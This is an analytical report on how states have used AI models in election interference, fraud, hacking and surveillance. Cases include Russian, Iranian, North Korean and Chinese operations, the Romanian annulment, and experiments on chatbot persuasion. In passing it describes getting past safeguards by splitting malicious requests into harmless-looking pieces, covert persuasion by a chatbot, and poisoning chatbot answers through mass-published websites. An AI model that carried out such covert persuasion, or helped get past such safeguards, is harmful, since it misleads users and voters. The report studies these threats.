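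The files described thousands of TikTok accounts that became active in the last two weeks of the campaign, and one user who had paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu, who had declared a campaign budget of zero. They also compared the online promotion with methods Russia had used elsewhere and reported tens of thousands of cyberattacks on election systems. The published files contained no proof that Moscow had ordered or financed the promotion. The payments alone do not establish Russian involvement, because Romanian businessmen or parties can also pay influencers.

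*Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the court's reasons: one candidate had received preferential treatment on social media, his material lacked the required labels, and his declared spending contradicted the files. The summary does not list Russian interference among the reasons. OSW's *Romania* (2024) quotes a passage in which the court objected to the use of AI, but Dobrescu's summary identifies no AI-made video or text that misled anyone. TikTok's recommendation system, which chose who saw the posts, may have been the AI that mattered most.

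In December 2024 Romanian journalists reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the government, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The party said that someone had hijacked the campaign. TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of the network of 25,000 accounts described in the files. The company had a reason to play down abuse of its platform, but it also had access to data that the intelligence services could not see.

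Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election in May 2025, has said that Romania has firm evidence of Russian involvement, according to Romania Insider's *Romania has solid proof of Russian involvement in presidential campaign, president says*. He also said that tracing the money behind Georgescu would be difficult and slow. At a European summit in Copenhagen that autumn, he presented an analysis of a disinformation network that Russia had coordinated since 2022, according to IPN's *Nicusor Dan presented in Copenhagen the report on the cancellation*. The Russian government denies meddling.

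A network active since 2022 could have helped Georgescu without having created his campaign. On 27 November 2026, Dan said the court had annulled the election because of undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). He has still not released the detailed public explanation he promised as a candidate, according to the Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania’s Annulled Election*.

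Some critics of the annulment have no sympathy for Georgescu. *The Second Round that Wasn't* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning" in a state under the rule of law. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that a court should not cancel an election on classified intelligence alone. Such material is hard for a judge to test, and a losing candidate has no way to answer it.

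The court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, replied in April 2026 that the decision rested on three reasons firmly based in the constitution, according to Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026). She said she had never directly felt political pressure. Prosecutors have since accused Georgescu of complicity in an attempted coup, but this can't justify the annulment because the alleged plot came after it.

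A report by members of a US House of Representatives committee blamed the European Union, rather than Russia, for interfering in Romania's election, according to Dumitrescu, in *US House of Representatives*. Dan answered that NATO, the EU and Britain had documented Russian interference across Europe. They had, but this doesn't establish who paid for Georgescu's campaign. Romania's main opposition party, AUR, calls the manipulation claims "pseudo", according to *Romanian nationalists claim they have ‘proof of a coup’ over canceled elections*. The presidency said in November 2026 that AUR's report "brings no new arguments to the legal debate", according to Rachieru (2026), in *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*.

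Romania is therefore a weaker example for claim 5 than many people assume. There is good evidence of hidden spending and a long Russian disinformation effort, but much less evidence that Russia ordered this campaign or that generative AI played an important role in it.

### Moldova, Hungary, Armenia and the United States

The evidence of Russian involvement is stronger in Moldova, which held a parliamentary election in September 2025. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)* traced campaigns by Storm-1516 and the R-FBI, a supposed human rights foundation that Prigozhin had set up. The campaigns used real pro-Russian influencers, websites filled with AI-generated articles, and fan accounts for celebrities such as Ivanka Trump, which reached millions of followers.

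An undercover BBC reporter joined another network, whose organisers offered people about $170 a month to post propaganda and taught them to write it with ChatGPT. The payments went through a Russian state-owned bank. This is better evidence than a similar writing style or website design, because the reporter saw the instructions and could trace the payments.

AI again supplemented older methods. In 2024 Moldovan police said that a network run by the fugitive businessman Ilan Shor had sent $15 million to about 130,000 Moldovans in one month to buy votes. Two days before the 2025 election, the authorities barred two pro-Russian parties over illegal financing, which limited voters' choices, as measures against interference had done in Romania.

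Before Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election, researchers at Clemson University found commercial marketing accounts spreading Storm-1516 stories. Many were linked to Nigeria or other parts of Africa and had switched from advertising to politics. The researchers concluded that someone was probably paying them. At least seven of the accounts also spread stories about Armenia, according to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026). This suggests that Russia, or a contractor, can hire the same distributors for one election after another.

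DFRLab, which investigates online influence operations, examined 45 Storm-1516 campaigns from the year before Armenia's June 2026 election. Most targeted Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, and one claimed that he would accept 250,000 refugees. Posts from 15 of the campaigns had 149.5 million views but only 175,781 interactions, about one for every 850 views.

Few of those viewers are likely to have been Armenian voters. About 91% of the posts were in English, and only two of the 15 campaigns used any Armenian. DFRLab concludes that the main aim was to change how outsiders saw Armenia.

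The fake news sites contained better clues to the use of AI. Articles in otherwise fluent Armenian contained stray Russian words, and some words joined a Russian stem to a correct Armenian ending. A human writer would be unlikely to make these errors, but an automatic translator might. Two of the sites shared an author, had nearly identical page structures and used addresses that had once belonged to real Armenian organisations. DFRLab treats such links as strong evidence of a shared operator, but notes that they do not by themselves identify Storm-1516 or anyone else.

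There is much less public evidence about Russia and the US midterm elections of November 2026. Two OpenAI reports, published in June and October 2026, described covert work from China and Iran on American political subjects, while the Russian operation in the October report targeted Latin America. This is weak evidence that Russia did not interfere in the midterms, because the public learned most of what it knows about the Internet Research Agency's posts a year or more after the 2016 vote.

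### A research centre in Latin America

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian operation it calls "Dark Clark". Its operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that the operators used the name Mia Clark to hire local researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The centre published more than 60 articles, many with original research, which gave it a credible record.

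The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, but some of their work seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

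Its greatest success depended on emails to schools, which anyone with an email account could have sent in 2016. By their own account, the operators posed as education officials in Lima and got schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

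The operators mostly used ChatGPT for reports to their superiors, and less often for faked material, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Some of the reports took credit for events the operators had nothing to do with, so any investigator who later finds them in a leak should not assume their claims are true.

OpenAI saw that the users wrote mostly in Russian and hid their location, and judged that they were in Russia. It found possible links to Politology, a successor to Prigozhin's influence network, but did not attribute the operation to it. Leaked papers published in February 2026 indicate that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over Politology. If the operation was linked to Politology, a Russian state agency was behind the research centre, but this conclusion relies on combining the findings of two separate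 investigations.

### Covert influence by the United States and China

The United States has interfered in many foreign elections too. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 81 American and 36 Soviet or Russian interventions between 1946 and 2000, some open and some secret. In 2022 Meta linked a network of fake accounts, some with AI-generated faces, to people associated with the US military. The accounts promoted American interests abroad. Reuters later reported that the Pentagon had used fake accounts in the Philippines during the pandemic to discredit China's Covid vaccine.

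Neither of these recent campaigns was about an election, but in 2023 American special forces were openly seeking deepfake technology for influence operations. There is no public evidence that the US government has used generative AI to influence a foreign vote. However, American companies and researchers, who have exposed many of the Russian cases, have less access to evidence of their own government's operations and perhaps less incentive to expose them.

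China's largest known influence operation, Spamouflage, attacks critics of Beijing. Meta has tied it to Chinese law enforcement, and its operators used OpenAI's tools to write comments and research the news. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a campaign against a foreign prime minister that Chinese officials apparently launched without using OpenAI's model.

A smaller Chinese case is more relevant to an AI race than the Russian ones. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts opposing new American data centres. If the Chinese government ordered this, it was trying to slow a rival's AI programme by encouraging opposition among that country's voters, a much milder form of the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect. But OpenAI needs those data centres, so it has an interest in presenting opposition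 to them as foreign, and many Americans object to them independently of any Chinese campaign.

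## Measured effects of election disinformation

Investigators can usually count what a Russian operation published, and sometimes how many people may have seen it. To show that it affected an election, they would also need to know how many of those people changed their minds, and how many changed their votes. Much of the alarm about election interference comes from treating a large output or a large potential audience as evidence that people changed their minds or votes.

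The Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at its height and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. But Facebook's estimate counts everyone who could have seen at least one item over two years. Many of them will have scrolled past it, already agreed with it or forgotten it by election day.

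### Russian posts on Twitter in 2016

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, measured the same people's exposure, opinions and votes. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April and October 2016, then asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected eight months of posts, 1.2 billion in total, from the accounts these people followed, and looked for posts by accounts that Twitter had identified as belonging to the Internet Research Agency.

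An estimated 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their Twitter feeds. But 1% of the survey respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

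People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move towards Trump's positions on eight policy issues, see the candidates as further apart, or switch their votes to him more often. The central estimate was that the posts reduced Trump's vote among these users by 0.18 percentage points, with a range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

Even the top of that range, with 0.78% of Twitter users switching from Hillary Clinton to Trump, would probably not have changed the result. Only 21% of adults used Twitter, so Trump's margin among all adults would have grown by about 0.33 points. Clinton needed to win Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and she lost Wisconsin, the least close of the three, by 0.77 points. This calculation assumes that Twitter users in Wisconsin were like those elsewhere and that the estimate is unbiased. The estimate may be biased because people chose whom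 to follow and Russia chose whom to target.

The study also leaves out Facebook and Instagram, and it can't show which posts people read. Its most important omission is the emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked. Newspapers and television covered them for weeks, which left researchers without a large comparison group of voters who hadn't heard of them. Kathleen Hall Jamieson argued in *Cyberwar* (2018) that the leaks probably helped to elect Trump by changing news coverage and the televised debates, but a study of Twitter feeds cannot test that argument.

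Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, had also found no effect, but with much weaker data. They surveyed 1,239 frequent Twitter users in October and again in November 2017, a year after the election. Their main analysis compared 44 people who first interacted with an agency account between the surveys to 1,106 who had not interacted with any. The two groups changed by similar amounts on six measures, including their feelings about the other party.

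A simple comparison of groups this size would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, which is large for political persuasion. Versions of the analysis with more cases gave the same result. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper that found changes in how often people tweeted and in their tone after the agency's bots contacted them, but that result is only a correlation.

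### A fake newspaper before and after AI

DC Weekly was a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles from partisan and Russian state outlets, changing little except the name of the source. Then they began using one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models to rewrite articles with a chosen slant. The published text sometimes included notes generated by the model, including one explaining that an article favoured Republicans and Trump.

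Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared 22,889 of the site's articles from before and after the change. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the earlier period, and the articles covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers also tested 20 articles about the war in Ukraine on 880 Americans. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main point, by about the same amount. Readers found the website equally credible whichever period's articles they read.

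AI therefore seems to have increased the amount of propaganda without making each article more effective. Matching the earlier articles was still an achievement for a 2023 model, since human writers at established outlets had produced them. But other things may have changed at DC Weekly in the same month, and the study has no readership figures. If the audience stayed the same size, the additional articles would mostly have competed for the same readers.

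DC Weekly also helped to spread a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress, which was debating aid to Ukraine. A false story may be able to influence policy by reaching a few legislators, without changing how anyone votes in an election, and surveys of voters would not detect that influence.

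### False claims in chatbots' answers

Some propaganda may be written mainly for machines to read. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers.

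Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates in a study published that August in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Of the 416 answers they collected from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda website, often with a warning that the source was disputed.

The two tests used different questions. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, in a way that assumed the claim was true, and as someone trying to spread it would. The overall rate depends heavily on this mix. For example, if chatbots repeated a claim in 5% of answers to neutral questions, 30% of answers to leading ones and 65% of answers to malicious ones, the overall rate would be 33%. NewsGuard also tested only claims that the network was known to have spread.

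Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the Pravda citations to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources have published little about. If they are right, a chatbot may repeat an obscure false story because its web search finds nothing better, but it has probably not absorbed Russian propaganda in general. Neither test measures how often ordinary users get false answers, which would depend on how often they ask about such stories.

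A test from the 2026 US midterms suggests that one person can fill such a gap. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation into the Ballot Brief, an AI-built website that one American controls. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Anthropic's Claude at first relied on established voter guides but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. A foreign government could copy the method cheaply, though the Ballot Brief itself is not Russian and answers that cite it are not necessarily false.

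### Persuasion in conversation

A language model can also argue with one person at a time, which the Internet Research Agency could do only by paying staff. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader shifted their ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

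| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, people had a £1 bonus that they could give to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers increased it by 7 pence, although their firm had raised money for the charity for years.

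AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it could deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

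*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models permitted to lie could substantially increase people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as reduce it, which is useful to a propagandist. Later corrections reversed the increase, and telling a model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to mislead. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. But these safeguards depend on whoever runs the model, and Russia could use an open-weight model without them.

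Conversations with chatbots can also change opinions of candidates. In a 2024 experiment, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. That was roughly four times the effect of typical political advertisements. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that similar chatbots moved ratings by about ten points in Canada and Poland. People gave these ratings shortly after the chat, and many could have moved several points without changing their vote.

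Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The additional donations had not continued either. A campaign that relied on such conversations would need to hold them shortly before the vote or repeat them.

### From the laboratory to an election

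In these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot, which ensured that they received its message. In ordinary life, people must both receive a message and accept it to be persuaded. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both steps when comparing chatbots with ordinary campaigning.

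For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for everyday tasks and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

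Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could not be distinguished from zero, while a single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to detect, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

The chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. It raised the policy in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the policy, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create openings. This explains only part of the difference between the covert and open conversations. Among people who received the covert arguments, the estimated effect was still about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about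 the policy, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing probably exaggerates the gap between the open and covert effects. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many covert arguments had had days or weeks to fade. If the 21-point effect faded as much as the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, about 3 points would remain some months later. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert argument in the day before the final survey, the covert effect on the broader measure was almost three times the overall figure, but still well below the open conversation's effect.

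Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to go on using it, a drawback for its operator. A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully or train a model specifically to persuade, but outsiders would then find the manipulation easier to detect. It should also have been easier to change users' minds about universal basic income than about a presidential candidate, because few Americans have firm views on the policy.

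This experiment is about what a chatbot's owner could do. A foreign government has a harder task, because it must first draw strangers into conversation. Suppose Russian bots managed to hold long conversations with 100,000 people in a country with 10 million voters, and 4% of those people switched candidates. Those 4,000 votes would change the margin by 0.08 percentage points, which could decide an extremely close election but almost no others.

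Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were superhuman at persuasion outside experiments, its effects should already be visible, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. The lack of visible effects is good evidence against very large effects but much weaker evidence against small ones, since many things move an election result by a point or two, and nobody outside a covert campaign knows which voters it contacted.

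The lack of an effect on Twitter in 2016 does not show what current models could do. The Internet Research Agency aimed its posts at groups such as Black voters, and on Twitter they mostly reached people who already favoured Trump. A model can answer each person's objections in any major language, and people now bring political questions to chatbots themselves, though not very often. In an Anthropic analysis cited by Velez and colleagues, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. Models have made persuasion much cheaper, but getting undecided voters' attention is still difficult.

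### Trust in elections

Many people who accept that foreign propaganda changes few votes think it does more damage by making people distrust elections. Eady and colleagues suggest that the largest effect of Russia's campaign may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, but they did not measure this. Bail acknowledged that his team had not examined public trust, according to PsyPost's *Study finds no evidence Russian troll campaign impacted polarization*.

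The suggestion fits a November 2018 YouGov poll, in which about two-thirds of Democrats thought it was probably or definitely true that Russia had tampered with the vote count in 2016, although investigators had found no sign that it changed any votes. But the poll can't show whether these Democrats would have trusted the result if Russia had done nothing, since people are often suspicious when their candidate loses.

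Voters' trust in an election seems to depend heavily on whether their candidate lost. According to the Pew Research Center, 21% of Trump voters thought the 2020 election had been run well, compared with 93% in 2024, when he won. American intelligence officials considered Russia the most active foreign country trying to influence the 2024 election too. If Russian propaganda were the main influence on trust, Trump voters' confidence would not have risen so sharply.

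Domestic politicians can also reduce trust in elections directly. In an experiment, Nicolas Berlinski and colleagues showed Americans unsupported claims of voter fraud that prominent Republicans made after the 2018 midterms. The claims reduced confidence in elections, mainly among Republicans, and corrections did not measurably restore it. The experiment is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a poll. A Russian operation that spreads such claims may add to the distrust, but voters also hear them from leaders they trust.

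The best evidence that foreign interference itself can harm trust comes from experiments by the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks, published in 2020. They described foreign interference in a US election to Americans and varied what the foreign country did and which side it helped. Even modest interference divided people by party, and they lost more faith in democracy when the interference helped their opponents. An operation might therefore do harm by being discovered, even if its posts persuaded nobody. Governments need to inform voters about interference, but exaggerating its effects could reduce trust further and so help Russia.

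Tomz and Weeks also asked people how the United States should respond to the interference. Most rejected military action, even when the interference had targeted their own party. Election interference can worsen relations between rival states, but these results suggest that it is unlikely to cause a war by making the public demand retaliation.

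## Security and human rights reports on North Korea and Iran

Neither North Korea nor Iran is known to have built an AI model that competes with American or Chinese ones. Kim Jong Un wants his armed forces to prioritize AI, and in March 2025 Iranian officials unveiled a prototype national AI platform, which they said used open-source software. Outsiders can mainly document the two countries' use of foreign models. American companies don't offer their models in either country, so users there hide their location to use them.

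### A remote job under a false name

Despite UN sanctions, North Korea has for years earned foreign currency by placing programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a group of these workers who used Claude at every stage of the scheme.

The workers first invented an applicant with a career history, a portfolio of projects and some matching cultural knowledge. In one exchange that Anthropic reconstructed, a user asked whether the University of Manchester offered computer science, then claimed a master's degree from there. The workers used Claude to tailor the CV to each job advertisement, rehearse interview answers and get help during coding tests. Once hired, they used it to write code, answer colleagues' comments and understand office chat, including, in one case, what a smiley meant.

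About 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job. Most of the activity was work on the visible parts of websites and apps, and 10% was interview preparation.

Anthropic did not trace anyone's pay, but an American criminal case shows how such wages can be moved. Christina Chapman received company laptops at her home in Arizona and kept them running so that North Korean workers abroad could log in and appear to be in the United States. She also took in their wages and passed the money on. The workers used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, worked for more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million. A judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025.

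Chapman's scheme ran from 2020 to 2023, mostly before ChatGPT existed, so the fraud does not depend on language models. Anthropic argues that AI has still removed a bottleneck, because North Korea used to need years to train each worker at an elite university. This is plausible, since some of the users could not do basic tasks alone. But good programmers have less reason to ask Claude for help with tasks like using Outlook, so Anthropic's evidence probably over-represents the weakest workers.

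The income figures don't show a jump either. In early 2024 UN experts estimated that the workers earned $250 million to $600 million a year. The FBI estimate that Anthropic cites, "hundreds of millions annually", is too vague to show an increase.

Other companies have found parts of the same fraud. In June 2025 Microsoft reported that North Korean workers were using AI to put their own photographs on stolen identity documents and were testing voice-changing software. It had suspended 3,000 of their email accounts. OpenAI described similar job fraud that month but could not establish where the users came from.

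### Wages and thefts

North Korea makes far more money from stealing cryptocurrency than from remote work, but there is much less evidence that AI helps with the thefts.

| Source of money | Amount | Documented role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Theft from the exchange Bybit, February 2025 | $1.4 billion | None |
| Other cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 | About $650 million | None shown for these sums |
| Remote work | Hundreds of millions a year | Some workers used language models, but nobody knows how much of the income depended on them |

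The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 governments, counted at least $1.65 billion stolen by North Korea between January and September 2025, according to The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025). The US State Department added another $400 million in January 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

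The Bybit thieves hacked the computer of a developer at the company that supplied the exchange's wallet software. They altered the software so that staff who thought they were approving a routine transfer handed over control of the wallet. Skilled hackers could do this without AI, and no public evidence shows that the thieves used it.

Google reported in November 2025 that a North Korean group had asked its Gemini model where wallet programs store their data and had tried to get it to write code for stealing cryptocurrency. This is the closest evidence of AI use in the thefts, but Google did not connect the requests to any particular loss.

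Another North Korean campaign succeeded without Claude. Its hackers pose as employers and send software developers coding tests that contain malware. They created four Claude accounts in October 2024, but Anthropic banned two before the hackers had entered any prompts, and they abandoned the other two. Outside researchers have since counted more than 140 victims. The hackers may have switched to another model or not needed one.

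The monitoring team consists of the United States and ten of its allies, who formed it after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's expert panel in 2024. North Korea called the team illegal and its findings fabricated, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Briefs U.N. on DPRK Sanctions Evasion*. The team's report draws on government submissions, private companies' intelligence and public sources, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025). So when the team and a security company agree, they may be relying on the same evidence.

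### Iran's invented journalists

In October 2026 OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation in the same report as the fake Russian research centre in Latin America. The Iranian operators posed as seven journalists and offered editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports.

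That is about six articles a month, which one person could write. ChatGPT probably helped mainly by making the English convincing, whereas the Russian networks use AI to fill hundreds of websites. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but OpenAI did not say how many people read the articles.

The operators also generated batches of social media comments that cast Iran as a victim, the United States as an aggressor and Israel as an unreliable ally, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026). The comments drew few likes or replies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the network posted more after the war with the United States began. The war therefore seems a likelier motive than competition in AI.

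Earlier Iranian efforts reached even fewer people. One account on X had 157 followers in January 2025, according to OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus*. OpenAI shut down another likely Iranian operation in August 2024 but had to ban it again the next year, according to its *STORM-2035* (2025).

OpenAI said the false journalists were in Iran but did not say who employed them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links each of three other operations to a named state propaganda institution. The users hid their location but repeatedly mentioned their employers and jobs in their chats. They used Claude to write campaign plans and manuals and to make official messages look like the work of independent foreigners. During the 2026 war, one of the operations attributed false claims to American research institutions, including RAND and Brookings.

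The Iranian government's opponents use the same tools. Anthropic also banned a network linked to the exiled opposition group MEK. Its operators had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then hold conversations with his contacts under his name.

### Hacking and reconnaissance

Iranian hackers mostly use language models as programming assistants. Google reported in November 2025 that an Iranian group had posed as students to get Gemini's help with malware. The group pasted in a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's work.

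Anthropic found several more cases in 2026. One Iranian user built software to compile profiles of hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Another used Claude to prepare handbooks for targeting American naval forces, drawing on ship transponders, public websites and the captions of military photographs. Anthropic did not report any attack based on them.

A third user wrote a program, aimed at people inside Iran, that could record keystrokes, take screenshots and steal passwords. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from this user, but its safeguards worked less well when the user split the job into harmless-looking pieces.

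These Iranian cases are less advanced than the Russian and Chinese ones in the same Anthropic report. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test whether security products could detect its malware and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Hackers in China ran agents that found more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. Iran therefore appears to lag in using foreign models as well as in building its own, although Anthropic can compare only the hackers it caught.

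### Dress rules and surveillance

The best evidence that Iran uses AI for repression comes from a UN fact-finding mission set up after the 2022 protests over the death in custody of Mahsa Amini, whom police had arrested over her headscarf. According to AccessWDUN (2025), the mission reported in March 2025 that the authorities were using drones to watch women in public places and face recognition at the gate of Amirkabir University in Tehran to find those without a headscarf. The authorities probably used road cameras for this too.

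The mission also obtained Nazer, a phone app that lets police and approved members of the public report women in vehicles. A user enters the place, time and number plate. The police system then flags the vehicle and texts its registered owner a warning that the police may impound it. *Iran turns to tech to crush dissent* reports that the authorities extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport in September 2024.

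Little of this surveillance needs AI. Nazer matches a number plate to a list of owners, much as the police platform in Xinjiang matched identity cards to cars. Face recognition does need AI, and it threatens women on foot, who can't be identified by a number plate. Iran did not let the investigators into the country, so they relied on witnesses, documents and the app itself. They could show how the system worked but not how many women each part of it had caught.

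According to its records, Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it linked, with high confidence, to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies. One unit claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It used Claude to help analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts. The other built a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected people's identities from social networks. Both units supplied data to a central system called Arman, in which each person's file held their national identity number, beliefs and criminal record.

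Iran buys surveillance equipment abroad too. In December 2022 the United States restricted exports to Tiandy, a Chinese camera maker, partly because the company had helped Iran's Revolutionary Guards obtain American goods. None of this supports claim 3, that competition makes states give up restraint. The Iranian government enforced dress rules for decades before it had these tools, and the women it watches are its own citizens.

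### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks used existing methods but were faster and cheaper than before.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) followed on 5 December and described campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. Many of the campaigns used ARTEX, a free tool designed to test a network's defences, which can automate an attack from the first scan to the theft of data. People still choose the targets, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

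Neither the FBI nor the American cybersecurity agency CISA has publicly attributed the rise in attacks as a whole to any state. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI did not identify the attackers and that CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. North Korean or Iranian hackers may be responsible for some of the attacks, but these warnings are not evidence that they are.

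Attacks are also getting harder to attribute. Anthropic says that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because criminals and lone activists now use methods that once required a state's resources. Some attackers run models on stolen accounts, so their activity appears to come from the accounts' owners. This matters for claim 4, that an AI race raises the risk of war, because a government that mistook a criminal's attack for a rival's might retaliate against the wrong country.

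### What the reports miss

An AI company can see what people type into its own models, but usually not what they do with the answers. It also can't see how they use other companies' models, and OpenAI has found that operators may use several models in one operation. Open-weight models leave the biggest gap, because anyone can run them without contacting the maker. Anthropic gives an example from Mali, where a consultant used Claude to design a mass surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system runs on local models, so banning the consultant did not stop it.

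Counting published cases can therefore rank states wrongly. Suppose state A runs 100 operations and uses American models in 20, while state B runs 40 and uses American models in all of them. If the American companies catch half of the operations that use their models, they will report 10 for A and 20 for B, even though A runs more than twice as many operations. Anthropic says it publishes its most notable cases rather than typical ones, and companies rarely give the totals needed to judge how common such cases are.

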